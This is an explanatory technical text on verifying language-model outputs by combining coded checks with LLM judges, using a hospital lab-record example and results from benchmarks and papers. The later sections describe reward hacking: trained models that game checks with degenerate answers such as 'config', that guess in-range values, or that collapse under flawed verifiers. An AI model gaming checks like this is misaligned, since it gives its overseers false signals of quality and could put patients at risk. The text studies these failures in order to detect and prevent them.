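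In child growth surveys, researchers use the share of implausible values to judge the whole dataset. According to *Anthropometric data quality assessment in multisurvey studies of child growth*, World Health Organization limits flag a child whose height is more than six standard deviations from the median for that age. Many errors fall within these wide limits, so researchers also check the standard deviation of the remaining scores. It is 1 in the reference population, and random measurement errors increase it even if no single value is extreme. However, a population with both well-fed and malnourished children also has a wide spread, so a high standard deviation doesn't prove that the measurements are bad.

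## Combining checks with LLM judges

Code can't check whether a summary is faithful to its source, and the LLM judges in He and colleagues' experiment missed reversed scores that code detected every time. Developers therefore combine the two in one of three basic designs. Suppose the hospital's model also writes a short comment on each laboratory record for the doctor.

- **Routing** gives each rule to one assessor. Code compares the glucose value with the report, and a judge decides whether the comment is faithful.
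- **Sequence** puts code first. A record with the unit "mmol" fails and never reaches the judge, which sees only the records that pass.
- **Joint scoring** has both assess the same output, and a formula turns their results into one score or one probability of error.

With routing, either code or the judge checks each rule, but not both. Running the code checks first saves calls to the judge, but the judge can't restore a record that code has wrongly rejected. Joint scoring can correct such a rejection, but it may also let a high score from the judge offset a proven error.

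### What a second assessor can add

Let c be the check's detection rate, j the judge's, and b the share of wrong outputs that both flag. If a flag from either is enough, the joint detection rate is:

D = c + j − b

We subtract b because the sum counts those outputs twice. The overlap b can't be larger than the smaller of the two rates or less than zero, and D can't exceed 100%. Hence:

larger of c and j ≤ D ≤ smaller of c + j and 100%

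Take 100 wrong outputs, a check that detects 30 of them and a judge that detects 60.

| Overlap | Both flag | Either flags | Missed | Judge's detection rate on errors the check missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge catches all that the check catches | 30 | 60 | 40 | 43% |
| Independent | 18 | 72 | 28 | 60% |
| None | 0 | 90 | 10 | 86% |

The last column matters when the judge runs after the check, because the judge then receives only the 70 errors that the check missed. A judge that catches 60% of errors in a general test may catch only 43% of these.

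The same bounds apply to false alarms. If the check flags 5% of correct outputs and the judge flags 10%, together they flag between 10% and 15%, or 14.5% if they are independent. The overlap on correct outputs can differ from the overlap on wrong ones. In the worst case, the check catches only errors that the judge also catches, but flags correct outputs that the judge doesn't. Detection then stays at 60% while false alarms rise from 10% to 15%, so the judge would do better alone. In the best case, detection rises to 90% and false alarms stay at 10%. The four individual rates are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine whether adding the check helps.

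A team has to run both assessors on the same labelled outputs to count the faults they catch together. In Mohammadi's refund experiment, the eight rules caught 200 of the 300 planted faults and the judge that read every step caught 257. Together they caught 259, or 86%, because the rules found only two faults that the judge missed. If the two were independent, they would have caught 95%. Independence is a risky assumption in general, since a gross error is often easy for both to detect.

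### IFEval and two benchmarks called IFBench

Much of the evidence on routing comes from tests of whether models follow instructions. Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It is a set of about 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction that code can verify, such as "write in more than 400 words". They chose code because human evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and a language model used as a judge may be biased or not capable enough. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval.

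Two later benchmarks share the name IFBench (one is sometimes spelled IF-Bench) but test different things. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced one to test verifiers. It has 444 pairs, each with two responses to the same instruction. The verifier must pick the response that satisfies every constraint over one that breaks at least one. In 264 pairs, the worse response breaks only one constraint.

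The IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tests the models that write the responses. It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and code checks all of them. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, although models of that generation did well on IFEval. An "IFBench" score for a language model usually refers to this benchmark, as in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). A score for a judge or a verifier probably refers to the other IFBench.

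### VerIF: one assessor for each kind of constraint

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides constraints into hard ones (length, format and keywords) and soft ones (content and style). Python code checks the hard constraints, and QwQ-32B, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, judges the soft ones. No step needs a reference answer. The paper tests this routing on the first IFBench, which the same group had built earlier. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the better response.

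| Method | Only hard constraints broken | Only soft constraints broken | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B alone | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

These figures look very poor next to random guessing, which would be right half the time, but ties presumably count as failures. A verifier that answers only yes or no often gives both responses the same mark, so code would fail on style because of ties, not because it scores the wrong response higher.

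Using code to check hard constraints is clearly right, because it did almost twice as well as the better judge. Peng and colleagues also conclude that advanced models can reliably verify soft constraints, but their results support this only weakly, because QwQ-32B picked the better response in fewer than half of the soft-constraint pairs.

The verdicts then served as rewards in training. The data had about 22,000 instructions, averaging 6.2 constraints each. The reward was the average of two marks, one from code and one from the judge, each 0 or 1. The table shows the results for Tulu 3 SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The IFEval scores are strict, the Multi-IF scores are for the third turn of a conversation, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints.

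| Source of the reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

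Routing beat a judge that checked everything by 2 to 3 points, a small gain given how much more accurate code was on the hard constraints. The choice of judge mattered more on IFEval, where replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B lowered the score by 7.6 points. Code alone did worst because about 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft, and code left those unchecked.

The benchmarks also use different assessors. IFEval uses code, and its score fell by 8.3 points when the coded reward was dropped. CFBench relies mainly on a language model with a checklist, according to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), and its score rose by a point without the coded reward. A team that evaluates its model with only one kind of assessor may therefore undervalue the other.

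The judge accounts for most of the computation. With QwQ-32B running on eight GPUs, computing the rewards for one batch took about three minutes, or 80% of the time for each training step. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts took two minutes on one GPU, and the model trained on its rewards scored 80.0 on IFEval.

### When nobody double-checks the judge

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models follow 21 constraints on business texts, and splits the checks between code and an LLM judge. Code checks format, vocabulary and sentence length, while GPT-4o mini judges eight constraints on meaning and legal risk. On 250 responses, the judge's agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the experts.

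All seven tested models had compliance rates above 92% on six of the eight judged constraints, and close to 100% on most of those six. The models may be that good at avoiding contradictions and vague language. The rates may also reflect a generous threshold, since Purpura and colleagues counted any mark of 5 or more out of 10 from the judge as a pass. Routing can't distinguish these explanations because it sends each constraint to only one assessor. A sample of human labels for each constraint would help, since a judge can agree well with people on average and still accept nearly everything on some constraints.

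### A verifier that sorts the constraints itself

VerIF's training data came with a label for each constraint, but a general verifier has to work out from the instruction which constraints apply and which assessor should check each one. Su, Xu and colleagues built such a verifier, called NSVIF, and describe it in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026).

1. A language model lists the constraints in the instruction and writes a logical formula that connects them, for example "A and (B or C)".
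2. It classifies each constraint as logical, such as a word count, or semantic, such as a positive tone.
3. It writes Python code for each logical constraint and a short prompt for each semantic one, which goes to a judge.
4. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the results into one verdict.

A constraint is "logical" here if code can determine whether an output meets it. A word limit is logical, even though breaking it is not evidence that the content is true or false.

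Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 outputs, of which 429 broke their instructions. The rates below are calculated from the error counts they published for GPT-4.1.

| Verifier | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for the whole instruction | 19% | 0.5% |
| Same judge with an optimised prompt | 90% | 44% |
| Three judges that debate | 73% | 15% |
| A judge for each constraint, joined by Z3 | 81% | 13% |
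| NSVIF: code or a judge for each constraint, joined by Z3 | 95% | 5% |

The plain judge accepted almost everything. With the optimised prompt, it caught most errors but also rejected almost half of the correct outputs. Splitting the instruction into separate constraints worked better than either approach, and checking the logical constraints with code further improved both the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs accepted.

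Most of the remaining mistakes happened where a language model passes input to the code. NSVIF accepted 23 wrong outputs, all because GPT-4.1 altered the text when passing it to the checker. The code's approval was correct for the altered text but not for the original. A program that reads the original output directly would avoid this. Of the 18 false alarms, 12 came from misjudged semantic constraints.

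Sorting constraints into classes can also fail. With GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, NSVIF scored an F1 of 37.3%, below the plain judge's 66.6%. The model put at least one constraint in the wrong class in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it treated a required topic as a logical constraint and wrote code that searched for the word "education". By the published rates, NSVIF then rejected about three quarters of the correct outputs.

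However, F1 exaggerates how well the plain judge did. Su and colleagues calculate it with correct outputs as the positive class, so a verifier that accepted all 820 outputs would score 64.6%. NSVIF with GPT-4o mini still gave the right verdict slightly more often than the plain judge (60.4% against 54.1%), although few users would tolerate so many false alarms.

NSVIF may also do worse on ordinary requests than on the benchmark. The benchmark has only eight types of logical constraint and two semantic ones, tone and topic, which the researchers chose because people rarely disagree about them.

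### CLEAR-Med: checks first, then another company's model

A sequence is useful when a wrong answer is worse than none. Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis*, describe CLEAR-Med, a system that answers researchers' questions about 532 infants with a brain injury caused by a lack of oxygen around birth. A ChatGPT model turns the question into a database query, runs it and drafts an answer from the result. The draft then goes through these steps:

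1. Code checks the query and the draft. Its tests cover units, arithmetic, declared ranges, missing denominators, and whether the query used the right patients and columns.
2. If a check fails, the draft goes back for repair with a code for each failure. The judge doesn't see it.
3. If every check passes, Claude, a model from another company, reviews the question, query, result and draft, along with a list of clinical constraints. It can accept, ask for a repair or abstain.
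4. A repaired draft goes through all the checks again. If it fails a second time, or if the judge is unavailable or gives an unreadable reply, the system gives no answer.

When a figure is wrong, the judge may only explain the error, and the first model must then write and run a new query, so the judge can't replace the wrong figure with an invented one. Su and colleagues' work suggests that the explanation matters. GPT-4.1 corrected all nine of its test outputs in fewer than five rounds when told which constraint it had broken, but when told only that the output had failed, it never corrected three of them in up to 15 rounds.

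Dehkalani and colleagues prove that the system makes at most two attempts and that every answer it releases has all the properties the checks test. The proof assumes that the database runs queries faithfully and that each check is sound, meaning that an answer can pass only if it has the property being tested. Released answers have all these properties because the system releases an answer only after it passes every check, and every other path ends without an answer.

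The guarantee covers only encoded properties, so an answer of 35% can pass a range rule when the correct figure is 53%. It also assumes soundness, which is easy to ensure for a range but harder for a rule that the query must use the right patients. The guarantee doesn't depend on the judge, since the judge can only reject answers. A system that never answered would satisfy it, so the share of questions answered also matters.

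Nobody has yet evaluated the checks, the judge or the option to abstain. The published accuracy figures cover only the first model's drafts. That model answered 25 questions five times each and got 83 of the 125 answers right (66.4%), while ChatGPT without database tools got 15 right. The researchers plan a separate study to find out how many of the 42 wrong drafts the later stages would stop.

A calculation shows what such a study would have to measure. Dehkalani and colleagues write the risk of accepting a wrong answer at the first attempt as a product:

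P(wrong) × P(checks pass, if wrong) × P(judge accepts, if wrong and checks pass)

The last factor applies only to errors that got past the checks, so the calculation doesn't assume that the checks and the judge are independent. Using another company's model may reduce the overlap between the drafter's mistakes and the judge's, but, as the researchers point out, it doesn't guarantee independence.

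Suppose the checks catch 30% of wrong drafts and the judge 60% of those that remain, with no false alarms. The risk that a wrong answer passes both at the first attempt is then 0.336 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 9.4%. Another 24.2% of drafts go to repair. If the second attempt is as accurate as the first, the system gives 82.5% correct answers, 11.7% wrong ones and 5.9% with no answer. Repair accounts for 2.3 points of the wrong answers, because second attempts can also contain errors that the checks and the judge miss. These figures are probably optimistic, since the questions sent to repair are likely to be the hard ones, on which the first model was right only 43.6% of the time.

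### One score from two assessors

Joint scoring needs a rule for when the assessors disagree. The best rule uses labelled data to estimate how likely an error is after each combination of verdicts. This example has 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and uses the detection rates (30% and 60%) and false alarm rates (5% and 10%) given above. In both columns, the false alarms are independent.

| Verdicts | Share wrong, if detections are independent | Share wrong, if the judge catches all that the check catches |
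|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 80% | 87% |
| Only the judge flags | 33% | 26% |
| Only the check flags | 23% | 0% |
| Neither flags | 4% | 5% |

When only the check flags an output, the flag is a serious warning in the first column and meaningless in the second. If the second column were true, a formula that assumes independence would therefore send many correct outputs to review.

Simpler systems add the results. The earlier paper by Peng and colleagues adds a score for how much people would like a response to the share of hard constraints it satisfies, with equal weights. A language model decides which checks apply and writes the code for them. On their benchmark of response pairs, this system picked the better response 75.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% when a language model's score replaced the coded check. On RM-Bench, which includes factual errors in chat answers, the same replacement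 raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.7%, so a coded check can also add noise when it has little to do with the task. Zhang similarly found that mixing weak unit rules into the verdicts of a stronger encoder slightly lowered its score.

Adding the two scores also lets style make up for a failed constraint. Suppose the preference score runs from 0 to 1. A response that satisfies three of four constraints (0.75) and scores 0.8 for preference gets 1.55, so it ranks above one that satisfies all four (1.0) but scores 0.4 for preference, which gets 1.40.

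Pyatkin and colleagues address this by using the preference score only when a response scores above zero on the coded checks. Such a response gains 1 point for a good preference score or loses 0.5 for a poor one. A response that scores zero on the checks stays at zero. This works for a single constraint. With two constraints worth 1 point each, a response that breaks one but has a good preference score gets 1 + 1 = 2, while a response that satisfies both but has a poor preference score gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. To prevent this, the method would have to apply the preference score only to responses that satisfy every constraint.

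A stricter method is to cap the total score. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool for assessing AI agents, which caps the total at the lowest score on any critical test. In one example, an airline agent cancelled the right flights but made four remarks that its instructions prohibited, such as telling the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense". It scored 85 out of 100 on the test of its replies and 85 overall, although its final state was perfect. Most of AgentPex's tests use LLM judges, so a single harsh judge can lower the total. A cap makes most sense when the critical tests are logical constraints checked by code.

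### Agreement about models and about single outputs

If coded checks and LLM judges give the same results, a developer might use only the cheaper one. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 600 office tasks in which AI agents receive contradictory information from other agents. Of the 3,284 required checks, 1,147 (34.9%) are coded and 2,137 use an LLM judge. The two sets of checks ranked the 15 tested models similarly, with a correlation of 0.90.

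The researchers derived these checks from a known successful solution to each task, so the checks aren't reference-free. That should make both assessors more reliable than they would be on new work.

The correlation is good evidence that either kind of check can separate strong models from weak ones, but not that the judge is right about a particular output. A judge that wrongly passed a fifth of every model's failures would leave the ranking much the same. The models' success rates also differed widely, from 3.0% to 28.7%, which makes them easier to rank. Among the individual checks, finding the right visual evidence had almost no correlation with resolving the conflict (0.02), so passing one did little to predict passing the other. A hospital could rely on such a ranking to choose between two models, but not to decide whether to store a particular glucose value.

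Other evidence shows that the judge's verdicts were stable. Three votes on the same question were unanimous 97.5% of the time, and judges from another company ranked the models almost identically. But the researchers had no human labels to check whether the verdicts were right.

### When a judge may overrule a failed check

Letting a judge overrule a check makes sense only if most of the outputs it rescues are correct. Let w be the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, m the share of these that the judge accepts, and r the share of correct flagged outputs that it rejects. The share of wrong outputs among those it rescues is:

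w × m ÷ (w × m + (1 − w) × (1 − r))

Suppose an LLM judge reviews flagged outputs, accepting 40% of the wrong ones and rejecting 10% of the correct ones. In the Greek health survey, only 11 of 416 flagged ages were typing mistakes. The judge would accept about 365 correct ages and 4 wrong ones, so about 1% of the accepted ages would be wrong, and staff would have 47 left to check. The hospital's checks described earlier flagged 600 records, of which 517 were wrong. The same judge would accept 75 correct records and 207 wrong ones. Letting the judge overrule the checks is therefore sensible for the survey but reckless for the hospital, even though its error rates are the same.

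For a plausibility constraint, the team therefore needs to know how often the rule's flags are false and how accurate the judge is on flagged outputs. The judge's usual error rates may not apply to these outputs, because it can also mistake a correct but extreme value for an error. The judge also needs evidence that the check didn't use. If it is given only a glucose of 54 mmol/L, it can do little more than repeat the range rule. If it is also given the report, and the report shows a glucose of 54 and a consistent osmolality, it has good reason to accept the value as correctly copied. The hospital might still want someone to call the ward, since a patient with that glucose level needs urgent treatment.

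A strict sequence like CLEAR-Med's can reject a correct answer when a declared range is only a plausibility constraint. If the true figure lies outside the range, a correct first draft fails before the judge sees it. A correct second query returns the same figure and fails too, so the system gives no answer. The system could avoid this by sending drafts that fail only plausibility constraints to the judge with a warning, while still stopping drafts that fail logical constraints. The theorem would then no longer cover the plausibility ranges.

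With a logical constraint, w is 100%, so every rejected output that the judge accepts is an error, however good the judge is. If the judge repeatedly accepts outputs that a logical rule rejects and turns out to be right, the rule isn't logical or contains a mistake, like the naive unit rule that rejected 97 mg/dL. The rule's author should correct it and rerun it on all the records, including those that nobody questioned.

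## What happens when models are trained against the checks

Developers also use checks as rewards in training, which improved instruction following in VerIF. But training changes which errors a model makes, so a check's detection rate measured before training no longer applies.

### How a range rule can teach a model to guess

In the usual method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the check scores each one. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the hospital gives a reward of 1 for any glucose value between 0 and 30 mmol/L, and 0 otherwise. For one badly printed report, the model returns 5.4, 54, 5.5 and 5.5. The 5.4 is a correct reading, the 54 has lost its decimal point, and the two 5.5s are guesses. The average reward is 0.75, and the correct reading and both guesses score 1, so training reinforces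 each guess as much as the correct reading.

Suppose reading the report gives the right value 90% of the time, and half of the misreadings fall outside the range. Reading then earns the reward 95% of the time, while a guess of 5.5 always earns it. With enough training, the model will drift towards the guess. If 4% of patients really have a glucose of 5.5, the result is:

| | Model reads the report | Model always returns 5.5 |
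|---|---|---|
| Wrong records | 10% | 96% |
| Flagged records | 5% | 0% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 0% |
| Error rate estimated with the old detection rate | 10% | 0% |

The Rogan–Gladen correction in the last row was exactly right before training. After training, it estimates that there are no errors, although nearly every record is wrong. This is called reward hacking, where the reward rises while the model gets worse at the task.

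Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse checks that accept every correct answer and some wrong ones, as logical constraints do. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) With such a check:

share correct = share accepted × (1 − share of accepted outputs that are wrong)

If training raises acceptance from 80% to 95%, but the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%, the share of all outputs that are correct falls from 72% to 66.5%. In the paper's simulations, the effect of training on correctness depended heavily on the share of accepted outputs that were wrong at the start. Correctness improved when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

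Moya and colleagues also prove that these errors can't be detected from the training record alone. The record contains the prompts, the outputs and the check's verdicts, and all of these would be the same whether the accepted outputs were right or wrong. Any alarm based only on the record would therefore go off equally often in both cases. The proof doesn't rule out detecting the errors with a second check on the logged outputs, because that check would add information about correctness.

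In one experiment, a small language model had to replace digits in a sequence, and the check looked only at the last two digits. After training against this check, 99.4% of the model's outputs passed, but only 2.2% were correct. The setup made the check easy to hack, because each prompt included a wrong answer with the right last two digits and the model had already been trained on such answers.

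### Answers that satisfy only the constraint

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found similar behaviour on IFBench, a benchmark by Pyatkin and colleagues. In addition to the benchmark's coded checks, they used LLM judges to rate how well each answer met the request on a scale from 1 to 10. A hack shows up as an answer that passes the coded checks but gets a low rating from the judges.

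For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked to explain something using exactly five numbers. Its answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but got a quality rating of 2.00. Its answer to the same request without the constraint got 9.33. Another model, trained on the coded reward, was asked to explain a piece of software without repeating any word more than five times. Its whole answer was "config". Before training, it had given a proper explanation that also passed.

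The study measures the damage by average quality rather than by counting hacks. It covers five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, each trained once with the coded reward alone and once with a correction called CALIF. The last column covers answers that failed the check before training and passed afterwards.

| | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Change in quality when a failure became a pass |
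|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 | |
| Coded reward | 44.9% | 2.96 | −2.05 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 | −0.28 |

Constraints might make some loss of quality unavoidable, since they can rule out the best answer. But they can't explain why answers that already passed before training also lost 1.26 points on average under the coded reward. In all three pairs of public OLMo 3 models that the researchers compared, the version after reinforcement learning also satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers.

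CALIF adds a measure of how natural an answer is as a reply to the request alone. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraint and once without. The program then calculates how probable the original model finds each answer, per token, when the constraint is left out of the prompt. These two values usually form a lower and an upper limit. During training, a new answer gets:

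- only the check's reward, if its probability is below the lower limit
- the check's reward plus a bonus of 0.1, if it is between the limits and satisfies at least one constraint
- nothing, if it is above the upper limit.

The upper limit is necessary because models can exploit the probability too. When the researchers used the probability directly as the reward, Qwen3-1.7B wrote long, repetitive answers. Their average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

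The correction cut the gain in satisfied constraints by more than half, from 18.0 points to 7.7, though some of the lost gain must have come from answers like "config". It needs only the two prepared answers per request and at most one extra pass through the original model for each new answer, with no judge during training. It would probably help the hospital less, because the original model may assign a high probability to a glucose of 4.5 copied from the potassium line.

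### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program compared each result with the correct answer, but the researchers altered it to accept certain wrong answers or reject certain right ones. Both models started at about 20% correct. The table shows their accuracy on new sums after training.

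| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
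| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

A delayed model learns more slowly but should end up at about the same level. "Delayed" is a generous description of OLMo's 80.0%. A model that plateaus stops improving too early, and one that collapses loses the ability it had.

The two trigger words had different effects because they appeared with different ways of answering. Models that began with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, while those that used "python" wrote code they couldn't run and invented its result. Egashira and colleagues measure this by calculating how far the true score of answers containing a trigger is above or below average. Triggers that were common at the start and appeared in worse answers led to collapse. When the program accepted anything containing the common phrase "reason step by", OLMo ended at 2% correct. It reached 89% with "let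 me verify", which appeared in equally bad answers but was less than half as common.

### What carries over to checks without reference answers

These programs all have the correct answer, so they reward only correct sums except where the planted error applies. A reference-free check often accepts most wrong outputs from the start. The percentages therefore don't apply to reference-free checks, but much of the mechanism should.

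The trigger words are the closest match to a format rule because whether an answer contains "Certainly" is unrelated to the sum, just as whether a record is valid JSON is unrelated to a patient's glucose. A schema reward could reinforce whichever habits produce valid JSON most easily. If the model writes valid records most reliably when it skips its reasoning, the reward could teach it to stop reasoning.

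The result for answers within 10% is probably too optimistic for a range rule. A model has to do most of the arithmetic to get that close, and the accepted range is different for each problem. The glucose range is the same for every patient, so a model can always pass by giving the same value. The researchers also tried accepting wrong answers only above or only below the right one. This accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up worse, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. A range has a similar effect near its limits. For a patient with a glucose of 29, a reading 2 too low passes and one 2 too high fails, so training favours low readings.

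False rejections do little lasting harm when the model can give the same answer another way. When the program rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese. The hospital's naive unit rule might similarly teach a model to convert mg/dL to mmol/L. But if a patient's glucose really is 54 mmol/L, the model can't pass the range rule by rewording the answer. The rule rejects the true value and accepts 5.4, so training would teach the model to report a normal glucose level for a patient who needs emergency care.

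If every answer passes a check, no answer scores above the average, so the model stops learning from the check and the check does no further damage. Constrained decoding has this effect on a schema reward.

### Auditing a check before training

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) looks for such patterns without training a model. Xin rewrote correct mathematical answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so any rejection was a false alarm. Xin also planted errors in some answers to find wrong answers that the checkers accepted. Across 307,420 verdicts, four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent versions that they are claimed to handle.

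Sorting the failures by category was more informative than these averages. For one checker, spaces, line breaks and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the false alarms. Another accepted 16.0% of answers that were off by one. Because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%, it accepted none of these answers when the right answer was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more.

These checkers also compare outputs with a reference answer, but the method needs only one correct output to start from. Besides planting errors, the hospital could rewrite a correct glucose of 5.4 mmol/L as 5.40 mmol/L or 97 mg/dL and confirm that both pass. It should also examine its tolerances. A 1% tolerance on an osmolality of 290 would allow a difference of 2.9, so a glucose of 8 would pass in place of 5.4. Xin ran no training, so the audit shows where a checker is weak but not what a model trained against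 it would learn.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared such an audit with training. Their models explained why a program had allowed or blocked a request, and the researchers could compute exactly which facts had mattered. One model was trained on a flawed check that tested only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision. It learned to cite everything, for example eight facts where three mattered. Its score on the check reached 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.87.

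Their audit measures selection error, the probability that a check prefers the worse of two outputs, with a tie counted as half. For a pass-or-fail check and an independent pair of one correct and one wrong output, this follows from the detection rate d and the false alarm rate a:

selection error = (1 − (d − a)) ÷ 2

The range rule in the first example has a selection error of 25% on the model's original mistakes. It never detects an error when the model always guesses 5.5, so its selection error there is 50%, the same as chance. An audit must therefore include the low-effort outputs that training could encourage, even if the model doesn't produce them yet. Arunkumar and colleagues did this by adding padded explanations to their test set. They found lenient checks did more harm than strict ones with the same selection error, and they recommend erring on the strict side. The padding appeared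 again in a second implementation, but the damage was much smaller.

Some lenient checks do little harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small programming models on either about three tests per task or about a hundred different ones. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new tasks the two groups differed by only 0.2 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests was about 15% and didn't grow over 400 training steps. Each task had its own wrong programs, so the models had no single trick to learn, as they would with a range rule. An audit of the untrained model's programs predicted fairly well which tasks would reward wrong answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

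### Keeping some checks out of training

A team should therefore keep at least one check out of the reward, chosen so that it can fail outputs the reward accepts. Suppose the hospital rewards the model only for returning a glucose within range, and the model returns 5.5 for a patient whose glucose is 12. The osmolality calculated from the record is 6.5 too low, so the held-out osmolality rule flags it. If that rule were part of the reward, the model could learn to change the osmolality as well. The team could also detect the guessing by counting the records with a glucose of exactly 5.5.

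Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, tested held-out checks of this kind, called trip wires. One prompt asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>", and the trip wire is triggered when a model returns the literal text "<<title>>". The results never affect the reward. With coded rewards alone, hacks appeared on as many as 65.7% of trap prompts. Guo and colleagues also report that a judge of whether the answer fulfils the user's intent cut the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. The trip wires cover only four known kinds of shortcut, so a low rate doesn't rule out others. The researchers didn't try adding the trip wires to the reward, so the experiment shows that held-out checks can reveal hacking but not how quickly they would fail as rewards.

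New types of constraint serve the same purpose. Models scored low on IFBench, and Pyatkin and colleagues, who built it, conclude that most had overfitted to a small set of constraints. Developers can also hold out a second judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scores from the training judge, GPT-4o mini, rose sharply, while scores from a separate panel rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger training judge reduced the gap but didn't close it.

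Coded checks still belong in the reward when a judge would miss a basic failure. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes agents that saved plain text under a Word file name and got partial credit from a judge that read only the text. The researchers multiplied the judge's score by 1 for a valid file and 0 for an invalid one. The reward kept rising with this rule but collapsed after step 40 without it.

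Held-out checks can reveal a problem, but fixing it takes information about which outputs are correct. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues labelled a random quarter of the accepted outputs and used the labels to make the wrong ones less likely. This raised correctness from 2.2% to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% from labelling all of them. Egashira and colleagues mostly fixed the plateaus by using their accurate checker at every tenth step and the flawed one otherwise. Fixing the collapse caused by "python" required the accurate checker at every second step.

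For the hospital, the best reward would compare each value with the right line of the report, because a guess of 5.5 would then usually fail. The hospital should still label a fresh sample by hand after training to estimate the new detection rate. If it trains many versions and keeps the one that does best on the held-out rule, it is selecting for that rule too and will need another rule that played no part in the choice.
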